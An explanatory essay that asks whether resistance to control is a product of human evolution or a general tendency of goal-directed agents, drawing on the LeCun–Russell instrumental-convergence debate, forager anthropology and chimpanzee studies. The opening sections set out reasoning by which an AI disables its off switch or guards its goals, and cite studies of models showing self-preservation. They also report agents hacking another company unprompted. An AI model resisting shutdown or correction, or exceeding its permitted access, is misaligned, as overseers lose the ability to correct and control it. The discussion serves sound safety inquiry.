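# Is resistance to being controlled an accident of human evolution or a general tendency of goal-directed agents?

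## What does it mean to ask whether resistance to control is an accident or a general tendency?

Control is one agent's power to direct, correct, alter or stop another. Resistance to control is whatever the second agent does to prevent, evade or undo that power, such as when a child wriggles out of a car seat, workers strike against a new rota, or a colony stops paying its taxes. Humans resist control so readily that doing so can seem like part of having a will. One explanation traces this trait to the particular history of humans as social primates, whose ancestors did better when they stood up to bullies. A rival explanation is that anything that pursues a goal has a reason to resist interference, because interference may keep it from the goal. The question matters in practice because people want to be able to correct and switch off artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which have no primate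 ancestors but do pursue goals that people give them.

### The exchange of 2019

In September 2019, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador presented the primate-history view to a general audience in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people expect intelligent machines to seize power because intelligence was a route to social dominance in our own often violent lineage. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, which helps an animal pursue its goals but doesn't determine them. Natural selection built the goals of survival and reproduction into even the simplest organisms as instincts. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need of a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

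LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments, which Ben Pace later reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, answered with the example of a coffee-fetching robot in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from the coffee. A person in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button, even though the robot was given no hatred, ambition or instinct for survival.

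LeCun gave five replies. First, staying on helps the robot achieve its goal only until the coffee arrives, and its owner can turn it off then. Second, only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Third, only someone incompetent would build it without a way to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong. Fourth, even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses. Fifth, a second machine with similar computing resources, built solely to neutralise the rogue one, would defeat it because specialised machines beat general ones.

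Later in the thread he argued that instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues only as steps towards something else, are psychologically "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? If he is right, a robot with a reason to stay on might still resist being switched off only weakly. But the evidence is thin. A solitary animal may have nothing to gain from ruling others, in which case we can learn little from its behaviour about how strongly it would act if it did have a reason.

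Zador objected to the word "optimal". He argued that a robot that kills people risks retaliation, since people could build protector robots at least as well armed, and that an all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he had only claimed the behavior was optimal in his model as defined, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. Russell's model proves that an innocent task alone can give a robot a reason to disable its overseer, but it doesn't show how often real tasks resemble the model, which was Zador's complaint.

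Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, summarised the disagreement. LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to build an urge to dominate into machines, while Russell thought dangerous behaviour could arise without one, from an objective that fell slightly short of what its designers wanted. The question was whether people could close that gap. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not, given what was at risk. By then the argument had moved away from whether the coffee robot has a reason to stay on, which LeCun had not denied. He compared the robot to a car without brakes, which would be lethal but which no one would have a reason to build. Russell pointed to Facebook itself, which had maximised clicks for years before dropping them as the wrong objective.

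LeCun also thought the discussion was premature, since nobody had a workable design for an autonomous machine. That objection no longer holds, because in July 2026 agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, on their own initiative. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments that should have contained the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Russell could say the same of the coffee robot. Neither man's explanation requires a survival instinct, and they differ mainly over how hard the problem is to fix.

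### Dominating, resisting, surviving, staying the same

According to the subtitle of the 2019 essay, AI lacks "the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others". This phrase combines several motives, but an agent can easily have one without the others.

Domination is control that someone imposes by force or threat for his own benefit. A warlord who raids peaceful villages for tribute wants to dominate. Villagers who slip away at night rather than pay are resisting domination, and they may have no wish to rule anybody. So even if LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, a highly intelligent machine might still resist control, as the villagers do. In Zador's forcefield example, the robot puts its switch out of reach but rules no one.

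Wanting to survive is also different from resisting control. A deer running from a forest fire wants to survive, though nobody is trying to control it. The two motives can even conflict, as when a hunger striker risks his life to resist his jailers.

The last of the four is protecting one's goals from change. A program with this tendency might let its owner delete it once an exact copy is running elsewhere, but block any edit to its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper that shaped much of the later discussion. An agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its goals. Bostrom treats this as in a sense more basic than survival, at least for software, which can copy itself and change bodies. For humans, survival seems more basic, but only because most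 people value staying alive for its own sake.

Different forms of control give agents different motives to resist. Shutdown threatens survival and retraining threatens goals, but people also resent orders that threaten neither, such as being told to tidy the office. Control is also broader than domination. An owner who switches off a coffee robot to repair it isn't dominating it, but the robot would still be resisting control if it stopped her. Much of the human evidence concerns people who stand up to bullies and would-be chiefs, so it applies only partly to a machine that refuses correction from someone entitled to give it.

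### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. A student who likes chemistry has learning chemistry as a final goal; one who needs the credit to get into medical school has it as an instrumental goal, and drops the subject if the medical school drops the requirement. From outside, the two students may look identical until that happens. ("Want" is shorthand when the agent is a machine. It describes what the machine's behaviour tends to bring about and leaves open whether the machine feels anything.)

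Bostrom built two theses on the distinction. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine could have the sole purpose of counting grains of sand. LeCun and Zador agree with most of this, which is close to their remark about horns. They dispute the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence.

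Bostrom also answered LeCun's point about weak drives, seven years before the Facebook thread. He disliked the word "drive" for convergent instrumental goals because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes overcome. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people file one because failing to do so would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want. On this view, how hard an agent works at an instrumental goal depends on how much its other aims depend on it. The claim is about agents that reason well from ends to means, and it may fit an animal or a clumsy AI system less well.

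### Why "accident" and "general tendency" are not opposites

Flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. It depended on a particular ancestry each time, but it evolved because flying is useful for many things, such as finding food, reaching mates and escaping danger. The human desire for independence could have a similar history. Selection may have favoured ancestors who resisted control because being controlled deprived them of food, mates and safety, whatever else they were trying to do. Over generations, people would then have come to want independence for its own sake as well as for what it helped them get. The desire would be an accident because it depended on a particular evolutionary past, but it would also fit a general pattern because being controlled can interfere with many different goals.

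Bostrom also allows for an intermediate case, in which a trait could be common to evolved social creatures everywhere but absent from machines. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and offspring, or if one from a social species resented free-riders, because evolution tends to produce such motives.

A claim about a "general tendency" also has to specify its conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the convergence argument in three steps. Self-preservation makes success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, and therefore they are likely to avoid shutdown. The second step doesn't follow from the first, because an agent may have many final goals, and something that serves one can damage another. If a robot wants to fetch coffee and also wants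 to respect its owner's wishes, staying on against those wishes helps with the first goal but defeats the second. We can't infer what the robot will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, made a simpler version of this point in the 2019 thread when she said that a sensible machine would know that coffee is not worth a life.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She observes that people asked to get a cup of coffee do not start hoarding resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. That is true, and most people fetching coffee have many other concerns, so Thorstad's condition applies. But they still protect themselves in ordinary ways, such as waiting for a gap in the traffic. Her example is strong evidence against the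 idea that any goal at all leads to ruthless self-protection, but much weaker evidence against a modest tendency that other goals can outweigh.

However, a tendency with enough exceptions explains nothing. Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that writers have defined the thesis so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction. This criticism is fair for many casual uses of the thesis. We can address it by asking what each explanation of resistance would lead us to observe.

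### Three accounts and their predictions

On the contingent account, resistance to control comes from particular evolutionary conditions and need not appear in agents without that history. LeCun and Zador hold a version of this account based on natural selection. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gave Quanta Magazine a more recent version based on the body. He argues that living things care about existing because they must constantly rebuild themselves or fall apart. A machine built that way would put its own upkeep ahead of the tasks we gave it, and might ask to postpone them. Current language models have nothing comparable at stake, because what they write does not keep them in existence.

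According to the convergent account, resistance to control results from pursuing goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. Geoffrey Hinton, the third 2018 Turing laureate, restates this in the same article, saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do what we asked.

The imitation account applies only to AI systems that learned from human writing. People resist control, fear death and tell stories about machines that turn on their makers. A system that learns to continue their writing can reproduce this behaviour, whatever its origin in humans. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an early version of this account, in which a chatbot that pleads for its life is playing a character with a survival instinct and need not have that instinct itself. This leaves a gap in LeCun and Zador's argument, because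 machines that did not go through natural selection can still learn the behaviour from the writing of people who did.

| | When no task is at stake | Once the task is done | When the same facts are told differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent account | Humans may still resist; AI systems should not | Humans may go on resisting; AI systems never started | Humans may react to signs of domination, such as a barked order; AI systems should show no resistance under any wording |
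| Convergent account | No resistance, unless control threatens some other goal | Resistance ends | Little change, if the agent still expects control to cost it the same |
| Imitation account | Resistance possible, if the scene resembles a familiar story | Resistance may continue, if the story calls for it | Large changes |

The middle column is LeCun's first reply to Russell, and Bostrom had already found a difficulty with it. Suppose an agent has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep checking, and acquiring the means to check, as long as checking has no downside and it values nothing else more. So resistance that continues after a task appears finished does not by itself refute the convergent account.

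The test in the last column can be hard to interpret, because changing the story can also change what is at stake. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two AI agents ran short of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The model could have been following the story, but an agent that reasoned carefully about its goals might also attack less in a game, since losing one does not kill anyone. The other five models never attacked under either wording. The percentages are all consistent with as few as six trials each, so the result is more useful as an example of the test than as an answer to the question.

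More direct evidence for imitation comes from tracing a model's answers back to its training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training passages had most affected an early AI assistant's answers, including one about shutdown. For the 52-billion-parameter version, the passages behind the shutdown answer were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with some desire to preserve itself. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that extended prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and attributed this to the weight of human writing about survival. Both findings concern what models say, so they don't establish why an agent would disable its off switch in the middle of a job. It might be drawing on the same stories, or it might have worked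 out that the job would otherwise go unfinished.

An AI system might resist control both because resistance serves its goals and because it imitates human text. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), explains self-preservation in AI systems mainly as an instrumental goal, since staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any other goal. He adds that imitation may strengthen it, because self-preservation and control over one's own circumstances are common themes in the text that the systems learned from. If both causes contribute, removing the task should weaken resistance, and so should describing the situation less dramatically, but neither change alone would necessarily eliminate it.

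## Why do people in small-scale societies refuse to be ruled?

The contingent account starts from people's resistance to being controlled, which anthropologists have described most closely in small communities without chiefs. People there resent orders, watch for anyone who begins giving them, and act together to stop him. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called such a community a reverse dominance hierarchy. Its ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to rule them, whereas in a typical dominance hierarchy a few individuals regularly get their way over the rest.

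### From cold greetings to killing

In a 1993 paper, which P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* excerpts at length, Boehm proposed that followers in egalitarian societies keep their leaders weak on purpose. He wanted to explain why people in independent communities of a few dozen to a few hundred members appear to live as political equals, when the African apes and humans in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states live in marked hierarchies. Most earlier anthropologists had explained this equality by circumstances that work whether or not anyone intends them to. Nomads cannot accumulate more than they can carry, herders can lose their wealth when their cattle die, and gambling has a levelling effect among some gardening peoples. Boehm thought such mechanisms could be powerful where they existed, but none of them exists in every egalitarian society. Many egalitarian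 peoples are settled, for example, and many don't gamble. He based his proposal on two things these societies do share, small local groups and a belief that nobody should be the boss.

People in a group must share the belief that no one should boss others about before anyone can enforce it. A leader in an egalitarian band is often a successful man with a forceful personality, but people expect him to be generous and modest and not to give orders. If he starts bossing others about, he breaks a rule that everyone knows, so the first person to object can expect support. Boehm later suggested that bullying, rather than incest, was a likely candidate for the first behaviour that humans condemned as immoral.

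SIUE's *BOEHM*, a set of university teaching notes on his work, lists the sanctions against a man who gives orders, from mildest to most severe. People first greet him coolly, criticise him and ridicule him, and through gossip they find out whether others share their annoyance. If he goes on giving orders, they openly disobey him. Next they ostracise him, refusing to deal with him though he still lives in the camp. The group may then move away without him or expel him, and the last resort is to kill him. Each step is harder on the group than the one before, and people seldom need to go far along the list.

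Boehm supported this with a cross-cultural survey of foragers and other societies, which includes reports of killings from widely separated places. In parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, Aboriginal communities killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, got rid of a quarrelsome man who was "strong in magic" by handing him over to another people's vengeance party. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who was making his own deals with outsiders. The !Kung (Ju/'hoansi) of the Kalahari sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed suspected sorcerers, because the anthropologist Bruce Knauft doubted that they were consciously singling out aggressive people.

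These peoples lived oceans apart, so they are unlikely to have learned the practice from one another. But we can't tell from a collection of successful rebellions how often a bully frightened his neighbours into silence. Ethnographers would also have heard about many of the killings from people who approved of them, so the accounts may be one-sided.

### The hunter whose meat is worthless

Richard Lee, an anthropologist who worked among the !Kung in the 1960s, recorded everyday use of the mildest of these sanctions, ridicule. A hunter who has killed a large animal is expected to play it down when he returns to camp, and the others call his meat worthless even if he does. One !Kung man told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that some day his pride will make him kill somebody. *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained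 Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) quotes him as saying that by belittling the meat, "we cool his heart and make him gentle". The teasing ends when the hunter stops boasting, but the band shuns him if he continues.

This example fits both the contingent and the convergent account. The hunter has given nobody an order and has brought home food that everyone will eat. His campmates are reacting to an early sign of domination, as we would expect if evolution had made humans sensitive to such signs. But the !Kung man's reason was about the future. An agent with no special feelings about boasters could adopt the same policy, because mocking a hunter now is much easier than fighting him once he is a chief.

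A !Kung man who refuses to take orders from any individual may still submit to the group every day. His campmates dictate how he may talk about his success in hunting, and custom largely settles who gets the meat.

### Weapons, exits and food

James Woodburn, an anthropologist who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, compared three African hunter-gatherer societies in 1982 and asked how their members stayed equal. He concluded that they did so partly because they intended to, as Boehm also argued, and partly because a would-be ruler had very little to threaten them with.

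Hadza men own hunting weapons that can kill a person. A man who is bullied can use them to ambush the bully with little danger to himself, so physical strength is less of an advantage than it would be in a fist fight.

People can also escape control by leaving. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) summarises Woodburn's point that foragers who move several times a year keep few possessions and change camps easily. Someone who dislikes a domineering campmate can go and live with other relatives, which leaves the domineering man with nobody to control.

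The third protection is direct access to food. Everyone can gather plants or hunt without asking an owner's permission, and can learn how by watching others. A person who can feed himself does not have to obey anyone to eat. Woodburn called such societies immediate-return because people eat food soon after they get it. In delayed-return societies, people put work into things that benefit them later, such as stored food, and they come to depend on whoever controls these things.

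If these conditions matter, people should do less to keep one another equal where the conditions are weaker. Thomson and colleagues tested this using a large database of ethnographies. They coded 666 observations about four African hunter-gatherer groups that probably have no recent common ancestry, and found six ways of maintaining equality: moving camp, keeping access to resources and information open, sharing widely, having leaders without coercive power, deciding by consensus, and enforcing norms. In the three more immediate-return groups, people formed coalitions, united by a shared morality, to suppress anyone who acted like a superior. The more delayed-return group used fewer of these six methods.

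This is the pattern Woodburn would expect, although the evidence includes only one delayed-return group. The four groups also came from a region anthropologists already regarded as unusually egalitarian. When Thomson and colleagues first searched hunter-gatherer societies worldwide, the 400 paragraphs they coded described some form of hierarchy more often than equality.

### Did everyone once live like this?

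Many researchers treat recent foragers as a guide to how people lived for most of human history. Knauft proposed in 1991 that political hierarchy followed a U-shaped curve, steep among our ape-like ancestors, flatter during a long period when people lived as egalitarian foragers, and steep again after farming spread, eventually producing despotic states. If he is right, humans spent a very long time in bands that restrained bullies, and could have evolved a dislike of being dominated through natural selection.

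The bottom of the U depends on the assumption that people in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, lived like recent nomads such as the !Kung and the Hadza. Singh and Glowacki (2022) question this in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, partly because farmers and states had changed these foragers' lives before most anthropologists arrived. In the 1920s, Tswana headmen took control of !Kung land with state backing, and !Kung leaders lost much of their importance. An observer wrote in 1928 that a !Kung leader had considerable influence over his community, but by the 1950s leaders in one !Kung area could not force anyone to do anything. Some of the equality that Lee saw may therefore have been quite new. Singh and Glowacki also suspect that some foragers became mobile to escape more powerful neighbours. If so, resistance to rule was a cause of their mobility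 as well as a result of it.

Settled foragers fit the U-shaped curve badly. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011) quotes Boehm's claim that an egalitarian political style is "highly predictable" wherever people live in small independent groups. But he left settled foragers out of his later database of 150 societies because he considered them a poor guide to the Pleistocene. The Calusa of Florida, for example, hardly farmed and lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food. Yet in the 1500s a hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 of their villages, collected tribute and supported full-time soldiers and priests.

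Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions of the world. They classify 17 of the 34 as unequal, meaning that they had large differences in wealth, formal ranks or coercive rulers. Only two of those 17, the hunters of the Russian Plain and the early Natufians of the Middle East, date from before the end of the Pleistocene. For earlier periods, their argument is indirect. Foragers tend to settle down and become unequal where food is rich and reliable, and people were systematically collecting shellfish by about 160,000 years ago, so some of them probably lived in unequal societies too. This is reasonable, but it infers social structure from diet. The claim that early foragers were egalitarian is no easier to confirm, because practices such as laughing at a boaster leave no archaeological trace.

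*Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* proposes that foragers in the last Ice Age deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. More recently, military societies among the Plains Indians had temporary authority to enforce order during buffalo hunts and war raids, when one undisciplined person could ruin the hunt or raid for everyone.

Altschul (2024), in *Whither dominance*, still describes the egalitarian past as the leading theory of human social evolution, but points out that modern humans take readily to hierarchy. He cites a study of ethnographies from 60 societies, in which respect for superiors appeared as a virtue in 133 passages and as a fault in none. This counts against the view that humans simply hate having superiors. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to bullies, since people can admire obedience to a good elder and still turn on a violent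 one. An ethnographer in a camp without chiefs would also have few chances to record what people thought of obeying chiefs.

People sometimes defer to others without being forced. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) put 800 people into online groups of ten and asked them to judge whether pictures contained more blue or yellow dots. After ten rounds alone, each person played 40 more rounds, choosing a group member to copy in each. They could see how accurate the other members had been and how often each had been copied. Influence quickly became unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, where 0 means everyone has the same influence and 1 means one person has all of it. Morgan and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies may be very old in our lineage. But nobody in these groups could compel anyone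 else, and a player who lost faith in a leader could copy someone different in the next round. People who freely follow an expert may still resist if that expert starts to threaten them.

So hierarchy probably varied more among societies at the bottom of the U than Knauft's curve suggests. If people lived under chiefs in some places and as equals in others, a fixed urge to defy every superior would often have got them into trouble. Singh and Glowacki conclude that human psychology is adapted to a wider range of societies than small egalitarian bands.

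### Equality without a taste for equality

Even the most egalitarian groups are unequal in many ways. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, document differences in seven areas: physical abilities, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property and land, and reproduction. They propose redefining an egalitarian society as one whose circumstances allow most people to secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. Under this definition, researchers look at whether ordinary people can stand up for themselves, rather than looking for equal shares or a general love of fairness as they did under older definitions.

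An experiment with the Hadza tested whether a love of fairness explains their egalitarianism. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* describes how Kristopher Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues visited Hadza camps in 2019 and played a game with 117 adults. Each participant learned that they had more or fewer tokens than an unnamed person from the same camp, and could give that person tokens, take some away, or change nothing. At the end, each token bought one banana chip. Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that the researchers held the interviews in private, away from camp, and promised to keep the decisions anonymous.

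Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that when participants had more tokens than the other person, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more. When they had less, 58.8% took from the other person, often more than they needed for an equal split. The most common choice in both situations was to take everything. The tokens ended up fairly evenly split only when the participant started with less.

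In ordinary Hadza camp life, someone with a lot of food will soon hear from people who want a share, a practice anthropologists call demand sharing. Stibbard-Hawkes argues that equality results when everybody makes these demands, even if each person is thinking mostly of himself. The experiment supports him, because nobody could demand a share in the private setting, and most of the generosity disappeared.

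But the participants weren't purely selfish either, since they took all the tokens in only a little over 21% of decisions. They were about twice as likely to take when they were behind as when they were ahead. Perhaps they minded having less than a neighbour, or perhaps a person with few banana chips had more use for another one. The game can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also more direct evidence about sharing food than about obeying people, because nobody in the game gave an order.

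### A special instinct, or many people able to resist?

An account based on self-interest explains well why levelling varies so much. Hunters who have bows and somewhere else to go can defy a bully at less risk. Where one group controls the only good fishing site, others may be better off putting up with its demands than moving somewhere worse. Singh and Glowacki describe a hypothesis that those who control rich resources can exploit others only until leaving or fighting would serve those others better. This would explain why the Hadza are free and the Calusa paid tribute without assuming that they had different instincts, and it also fits the convergent account.

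The idea that goal-directed agents generally resist control explains less well why people join together to punish a bully. If a camp has to kill a violent man, each person would be safer letting somebody else do it. A camp where everyone reasoned this way might do nothing. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *The Perpetual Struggle* that morality helps people overcome this problem. People who are outraged by the bully, or who have promised to help, may join in without calculating whether they would benefit. Arguing over whether a man has done wrong, and whether a punishment is impartial or a personal grudge, also helps people agree on a plan. That kind of moral anger looks more like the product of a particular social history than something any goal would produce.

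Self-interest also leaves open why people want autonomy. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden include status and autonomy among the interests that people pursue. Autonomy could be an instrumental goal, because it helps people get food, or a final one. Thomson and colleagues mention that parents in some egalitarian societies ask their children to help with chores while affirming the children's right to refuse. Chores like fetching water are minor, so these parents seem to value a child's freedom to say no even when little depends on it. They may also be teaching children to resist control as adults.

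*Egalitarianism* (Laws, 2022) notes that anthropologists have long disagreed about whether shared values or shared circumstances sustain equality. Equality sometimes survives a change in circumstances, and one explanation is that people pass down their levelling practices. A Hadza child grows up hearing adults demand shares and insult people who have too much. The behaviour could therefore be learned, rather than instinctive or worked out afresh by each person.

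All of this evidence fits people who look after their own interests, care about their standing, become angry at bullies and live where they can resist them. It doesn't require an instinct for equality. The anger may well be an evolved trait, but weapons, food and the ability to leave explain much of where it succeeds.

### Why people submitted to kings

History since the first large states seems to count against the idea that humans deeply resist being ruled. Between about 6,000 and 5,000 years ago, kings appeared who held nearly absolute power and claimed to be gods. Their subjects mostly obeyed, and so did many later peoples under emperors and landlords.

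Buchanan argues that hierarchy and resistance evolve together, as parasites and immune systems do. Rulers find ways to control people, their subjects find ways to resist, and the rulers adapt. He thinks humans inherited a disposition to control others, a disposition to resist control, and a capacity to judge when it is better to submit. If he is right, people may have obeyed for long periods because resisting looked hopeless.

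He gives several reasons why the methods of a forager band fail in a kingdom. Band members know each other well and must go on living together, so a person who backs out of a plan against a bully damages his reputation. In a kingdom, most of the people needed for a revolt are strangers, and the king's soldiers have the best weapons and the training to use them. Unlike a camp bully, who only takes, a king may also organise work and defence that benefit his subjects, even while he keeps an unfair share. Getting rid of him can therefore leave them worse off.

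According to Buchanan, much of the struggle then became an argument over which kinds of power are legitimate. Kings claimed divine right, and their opponents replied with natural rights and the rule of law. These ideas could spread beyond the people who first used them. The English barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 wanted to protect themselves, but their principle that the king was not above the law later limited the king's power over everyone else. Buchanan also argues against idealizing life before kings, since men in many forager societies continued to dominate women after dealing with the male bullies.

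This theory risks fitting any behavior, since it attributes rebellion to a disposition to resist and obedience to a judgment that submitting is better. An observer would struggle to tell whether a peasant obeys because he believes his king is a god or because he fears the king's soldiers. Buchanan accepts that culture affects whether people see a hierarchy as domination, which makes his account more realistic but harder to test.

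A fairer test is to look at cases where resistance suddenly became easier. In medieval Europe, aristocrats who needed loans from the rising middle class granted towns charters of liberties, and runaway serfs took refuge in those towns. Serfs who stayed on the estates could then bargain for better terms, because their lords knew they might leave too. We would expect this if many serfs had been obeying because they had no alternative. Their bargaining power could grow even if they wanted freedom no more than before.

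## Do other primates resist domination?

If people resist domination because of their ancestry, some of our primate relatives should too. Humans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos all descend from an African ape that lived about seven million years ago. Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argued that this ape disliked being dominated, long before moral codes or spears existed. He had studied wild chimpanzees and collected reports on human foragers.

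### How to infer the behaviour of an extinct ape

Fossils preserve few traces of behaviour, so researchers compare the ancestor's living descendants. If all four species behave alike, they probably inherited the behaviour, since four lines are unlikely to have developed it independently. The primatologist Richard Wrangham used this reasoning in 1987 to conclude that the ancestor lived in fairly closed groups that were hostile to one another. He couldn't tell whether males within a group formed alliances, because the living species differ in this respect.

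Boehm applied the method to rank. Gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos all have dominance hierarchies, but egalitarian foragers seem not to. He dealt with this by counting a forager band as a reversed hierarchy. Some of his critics thought that foragers simply had very little hierarchy. If they are right, his conclusion about the ancestor doesn't follow.

The method also assumes that two lines rarely evolve the same trait independently, so we can't use it to find out how often that happens. If almost any animal that pursues goals comes to resist control, four lines of apes could each have developed the trait without inheriting it from a common ancestor.

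### Dominating, submitting and resenting it

Early researchers of animal behaviour explained hierarchies by two dispositions, to dominate and to submit. In the simplest version, an animal sizes up its opponent and then either dominates or submits. Boehm added a third disposition, to resent being dominated. In his view, chimpanzees often still want to win when they submit. They hold back out of fear or because they get something from the relationship, such as protection, and they may rebel when they see a chance.

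Part of Boehm's evidence is a call known as the waa-bark, or waa. Goblin was for a long time the alpha, or top-ranking male, at Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall studied wild chimpanzees. When he started a charging display, the others screamed and climbed trees. Once they were out of his reach, some of their screams turned into waas, which Goodall interpreted as defiance. Boehm reviewed several hundred hours of videotape and judged that many of the waas at Gombe, and probably most, came from subordinates expressing hostility to a superior from a safe distance. But chimpanzees also make the call when they hunt or find a python, and a large female once used it to stop a juvenile from hurting a smaller one. The call seems to express several kinds of hostility, so it doesn't by itself show that the caller resents being dominated.

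Personality research offers some support for an inherited disposition to dominate. *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience* (McNaughton and Lages, 2024) quotes the psychologist Alexander Weiss, whose findings are consistent with the common ancestor of great apes and humans having a single dominance trait that combined boldness and assertiveness. However, such traits measure how good an animal is at rising in rank, so an ape could score low and still hate being bullied.

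### Goblin's return and Jimoh's retreat

Goblin lost his position to a much younger male, Wilkie, after a fight over a female. His wounds became infected, and he would probably have died if a visiting vet hadn't treated him. When he recovered and tried to regain his position, the younger males joined together and drove him away. He spent some time on the edge of the community before working his way back in at a much lower rank. Boehm compared this to the way foragers ostracise a man who won't stop giving orders.

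Observers at Gombe saw a large coalition of chimpanzees keep a former alpha from regaining power only once in 35 years. At Mahale, another site in Tanzania, several males and females helped chase off an exiled alpha in 1991. In both cases the community already had a new alpha, who sided with the coalition. The other chimpanzees may have resented their old ruler, but they may also have been backing the likely winner. Neither community tried to do without an alpha.

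An episode at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta looks more like what foragers do. The females there had attacked and rejected several males before they accepted a small one called Jimoh as alpha. Jimoh once caught an adolescent male, Socko, mating in secret with one of his favourite females. He would usually only have chased Socko off, but this time he kept chasing him all round the enclosure. A few females began to bark in protest, looking round to see how the others were reacting. More joined in, including the top-ranking female, until the whole group was calling. Jimoh stopped, with a nervous grin. The primatologist Frans de Waal, who described the scene, had little doubt that the females would have stepped in together if he had kept going.

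The females limited what their alpha could do without replacing him, and most of them were protecting another chimpanzee. An account based on each animal's own goals doesn't easily explain why they would protect others, although they may also have been protecting themselves, since a furious male chasing another around an enclosure endangers bystanders. The females at Yerkes also lived together all the time, while wild female chimpanzees spend much of their time apart and have fewer chances to join forces. Boehm deliberately used evidence from captivity because he wanted to know what the ancestor was capable of, so the episode is better evidence of that capacity than of how often wild apes restrain their alphas.

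Boehm had less evidence from the other apes. Captive gorilla females had rejected a new silverback (a fully mature male) in favour of a younger male who already lived with them. Bonobo females worked together in groups of three or more, but researchers had not seen them form very large coalitions within their communities. Boehm called it only "probable" that groups of the common ancestor could unite against a dominant member.

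### A third disposition, or a dislike of losing?

Boehm conceded that resentment might be a side effect of the drive to dominate rather than a separate disposition, since a chimpanzee that wants high rank will dislike being subordinate. He did not object to that view, provided its supporters accepted that subordinates are often waiting for an opportunity.

The difference matters more for AI than it did for Boehm. If resentment of being dominated is only a side effect of the urge to dominate, an agent without that urge would not feel the resentment either. LeCun and Zador could then extend their argument that machines need not seek power to claim that machines need not resist control.

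We can separate the two explanations by looking at animals that rarely compete for rank. If resentment is a side effect of ambition, these animals should tolerate coercion more readily, and the most ambitious animals should resist hardest. If resentment is a separate disposition, some animals should fight off a bully and then show no interest in taking his place. Male chimpanzees are poor subjects for this test because the males who rebel usually want the top position too.

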